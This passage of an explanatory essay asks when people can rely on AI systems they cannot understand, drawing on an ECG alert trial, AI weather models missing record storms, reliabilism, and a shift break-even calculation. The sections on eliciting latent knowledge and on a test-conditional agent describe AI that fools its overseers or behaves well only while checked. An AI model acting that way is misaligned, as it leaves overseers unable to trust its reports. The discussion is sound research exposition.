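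Most of the benefit was among patients the model had rated as high-risk, whose death rate was about 31 percent lower with the warnings. Lin and colleagues found that these patients received more intensive care, which may explain why fewer of them died. But Iapoce (2024), in *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality*, reports that the mechanism is not yet fully known.

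A trial like this can catch a problem that accuracy tests miss. Comparing deaths with and without the pneumonia model's asthma rule would have shown that the rule was dangerous, even if nobody had read the model.

But such trials are rare. When the ECG result appeared, Topol had just reviewed 88 published randomized trials of medical AI, and none had deaths as its main outcome (*When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*). Taj, Osman and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2026 in which doctors used AI advice on real patients (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 2026). They found nine, and the ECG trial was still the only randomized one with deaths as its main outcome.

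A later trial gave hospital doctors AI readings of ECGs to detect weakly pumping hearts. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports no significant difference in deaths within 30 days, at 4.3 percent with the readings and 4.5 percent without. This does not refute the earlier result, because this model detected something else. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17 percent of patients in both groups, so the readings seem to have changed little about patients' care. A trial measures what happens when particular people respond to a particular system, so its result may not hold in a hospital where nobody acts on the warnings, or after the developer retrains the model.

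Responding to the Taiwanese warning was also safe, since a doctor who examined a patient unnecessarily lost only some time. If the same unexplained score had led doctors to operate or withdraw treatment, the hospital would have needed much stronger evidence before trying it.

### Forecasts and record storms

Weather forecasters get evidence every day of how well their models work. A conventional forecast solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. Nobody can read what the model has learned as a set of physical laws.

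The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts added such a model to its official service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The Centre reported improvements of up to 20 percent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's GenCast outperformed the Centre's leading physics-based system on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. The American weather agency NOAA introduced its own AI models in December 2025. Its main one predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer range than the agency's conventional model, but predicted their strength less well.

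This track record is unusually good evidence because forecasters can check predictions within days against thermometer and satellite readings that the model can't influence, and they have thousands of results to compare.

But a model that does well on average can still fail in the cases that matter most. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

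The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But the version trained without strong storms predicted that Category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were. Anyone who judged the versions by their overall scores would have missed this. More encouragingly, when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

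In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in leading AI models, which forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind less accurately than the European Centre's physics-based model. Equations for the movement of air still apply in a storm stronger than any on record, whereas a learned pattern may not. Forecasters can deal with this by running both kinds of model and paying particular attention when they disagree about an approaching storm.

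### Can reliability replace understanding?

The philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma defended this kind of reliance in 2021. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a person is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, even if the person doesn't understand the process. People trust their memory on a similar basis without knowing how it works. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the software against known results, checking that small changes don't disrupt it, a history of successful use, and expert judgement.

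Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor must be justified in believing a result before acting on it, but that even a reliable result is not enough to decide what to do. A doctor could have a trustworthy estimate that a treatment would give a patient three more months and still not know whether the patient wants them.

An objection to reliabilism that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998 is particularly awkward for AI. Any result belongs to many groups of results, and the process may be reliable in some groups and not in others. The hospital's program might be right for 97 percent of all scans, 99 percent of scans from the old machine and 70 percent of scans of patients under 40. A 35-year-old patient scanned on the old machine belongs to all three groups. To choose which figure to rely on, her doctor needs some idea of what affects the program's accuracy, which is hard to know when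 the program uses an unexplained texture.

Luigi Scorzato went further in 2024, arguing that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability from statistics alone, and that any such assessment requires interpretability. Sun and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. Statistics on ordinary weather did not reveal the model's weakness, and the researchers knew to look for one because they understood storms. But they could design a test that exposed it using only general knowledge of how a system learns and what it might meet in use, without understanding the model's internal calculations.

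Durán and Jongsma could reply that expert judgement is one of their sources of evidence. That answers Scorzato reasonably well, but it concedes that, although reliability can replace an account of how a system reached an answer, people still need to understand the subject well enough to know where the system might fail.

### When people cannot check the answer

Proof checks, trials and track records work only if people can tell a good result from a bad one. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, described a case in which people cannot. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to the owners.

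A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the video would look as if the diamond were still there. But the AI may have worked out what would happen to the diamond in order to predict the video, so its internal numbers could contain the fact that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such facts out of the AI *eliciting latent knowledge*.

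The obvious approach is to train a second model, the "reporter", to read the internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would give it the correct answers in cases they understand. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- a direct translator: internal numbers → what happened to the diamond → answer
- a human simulator: internal numbers → what a person watching would believe → answer

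They disagree only when people are fooled about what happened, which is when the owners most need the truth. Every training example comes from a case where people can tell what happened, so more examples of the same kind would not help, just as more cases could not separate honesty from "schmonesty".

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator, such as rewarding simpler or faster reporters. For each, they described a case where training would still produce the human simulator. For instance, if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them might take more computing than predicting what a person would think. These are imagined worst cases. The problem would be much easier if machines naturally formed concepts like ours.

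Evidence from simpler cases is somewhat encouraging. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then trained simple probes to read the right answer from the models' internal numbers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can give a wrong answer while its internal numbers still contain a usable version of the right one. But the researchers had planted the mistakes and knew every correct answer, so they could measure their success in a way the owners of the vault could not.

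People might want to give advanced AI some tasks whose results they cannot reliably check. If an AI proposes a 30-year economic plan, nobody can run a trial of it in time, and the official statistics might improve because the plan had changed how officials collect them. An explanation that merely persuades people would not help, because a human simulator would also produce one.

### Conditions for acceptance

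A useful check has to be independent of the system it checks. Lean's checkers don't depend on the model that wrote the proof, and a weather model has no effect on the thermometers used to test its forecasts. The vault's camera isn't independent in this way, because the plan can change what the camera shows.

What people need besides a check depends on how much the check covers. Lean checks every step of the proof in question, so nobody has to assume that the proof resembles earlier ones or that its author was honest. A trial or a track record covers only past cases, and people have to extend it to new ones. That is reasonable if conditions stay much the same and no adversary is searching for exceptions, as the program that beat KataGo did.

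Whether the system has aims of its own also matters. The ECG model turns a recording into a score and has no goal that depends on what the doctor does. An AI agent might behave well only while people are testing it, and then even a long record of success would be poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Finally, if people can reverse a system's errors, it is acceptable to discover some of them through use.

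| Condition | Riemann proof | ECG warning | Weather forecast | Diamond vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Every step | Deaths in a trial | Measurements within days | None |
| Stable conditions | Not needed | In similar hospitals | Except for record extremes | Unknown |
| No adversary | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No, there is a thief |
| Reversible errors | Mostly | Mostly, for false alarms | Not for a missed storm | No |
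| No doubt about aims | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No |

The hospital's scan program falls between the ECG warning and the weather forecast. Biopsies check its results independently, but they are slow and miss patients the program did not flag. Nobody is likely to tamper with the scans, and the program has no aims. A doctor can follow a false alarm with another test, but a missed tumour may be impossible to treat by the time anyone finds it. The weakest point is stability, because the hospital will eventually buy a new scanner.

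### How many unusual cases are too many?

Stability is a matter of degree, so the hospital needs to know how much change it can tolerate. Suppose the hospital can choose between the program that uses the texture and a readable one that uses only signs doctors recognize. In this example, with invented figures, the texture program is right for 97 percent of ordinary scans but only 60 percent after a shift, such as a change of scanner. The readable program is right for 93 percent before the shift and 90 percent after it.

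If s is the share of scans affected by a shift, the overall accuracies are:

alien: 0.97(1 − s) + 0.60s = 0.97 − 0.37s

readable: 0.93(1 − s) + 0.90s = 0.93 − 0.03s

The two programs are equally accurate when 0.04 = 0.34s, or s = 0.118. The alien program is more accurate overall as long as fewer than about 12 percent of scans are affected. If 5 percent are affected, it gets 23 more scans right per thousand.

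The hospital can raise the break-even point by detecting shifts. Suppose software compares each scan with the training scans and sends unusual ones to the readable program. It catches a share d of the shifted scans but also diverts a share f of the ordinary ones by mistake. Errors on shifted scans may also do more harm than others, by a factor h. If each program is as accurate on the diverted scans as on others of the same type, the break-even point becomes

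s = 0.04(1 − f) / [0.04(1 − f) + 0.30(1 − d)h]

The 0.04 is the alien program's advantage on ordinary scans, and the 0.30 is its disadvantage on shifted ones.

| Situation | Alien program is better below |
|---|---|
| No detection, all errors equally harmful | 12% shifted |
| Detector catches 80% of shifted scans, diverts 5% of ordinary ones | 39% |
| No detection, errors on shifted scans five times as harmful | 2.6% |
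| Same detector, errors on shifted scans five times as harmful | 11% |

With a detector this good, the alien program would be attractive even if shifts were common. The third row is closer to the situation of a weather service without a physics-based model. Very strong storms are rare, but a bad forecast of one can lead to far more deaths than many bad forecasts of drizzle.

A shift often affects every scan at once. Suppose the hospital uses the alien program for two years and then replaces its scanner. Staff eventually notice the fall in accuracy and switch to the readable program. Compared with the readable program, the alien program gets 4 more scans per hundred right before the replacement and 30 fewer per hundred afterward. It still gives more correct answers overall if staff notice within about 14 weeks. They would need few results to notice, because 20 scans should produce fewer than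 one error at 97 percent accuracy and about eight at 60 percent. But those results may not arrive in time if biopsies and follow-up take months.

The overall figure can also hide which patients are affected by the errors. If the 5 percent of shifted scans all came from one clinic with different equipment, the alien program would be wrong for 40 percent of that clinic's patients, compared with 10 percent under the readable program. Those patients could reasonably object, even though the hospital would make fewer mistakes overall.

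The calculation fails when someone can choose the cases. An opponent who finds a weakness will use it every time, so s could approach 100 percent whatever it was during testing. The calculation also fails for an AI agent whose bad behaviour depends on whether anyone is checking. Improving its average performance from 97 to 99 percent would not make the remaining 1 percent harmless.

Even without an opponent, the hospital would have trouble finding the 60 percent figure, because it describes conditions the program has not yet encountered. If the figure were 80 percent, the first break-even point would rise from 12 to 29 percent, and if it were 40 percent, the break-even point would fall to about 7 percent. The hospital could estimate the figure much as Sun and colleagues did with storms, by training the program without any scans from one machine and testing it on those scans. Repeating this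 for each machine and each age group would give a range of results, but the range would cover only the kinds of change that someone had thought to test.
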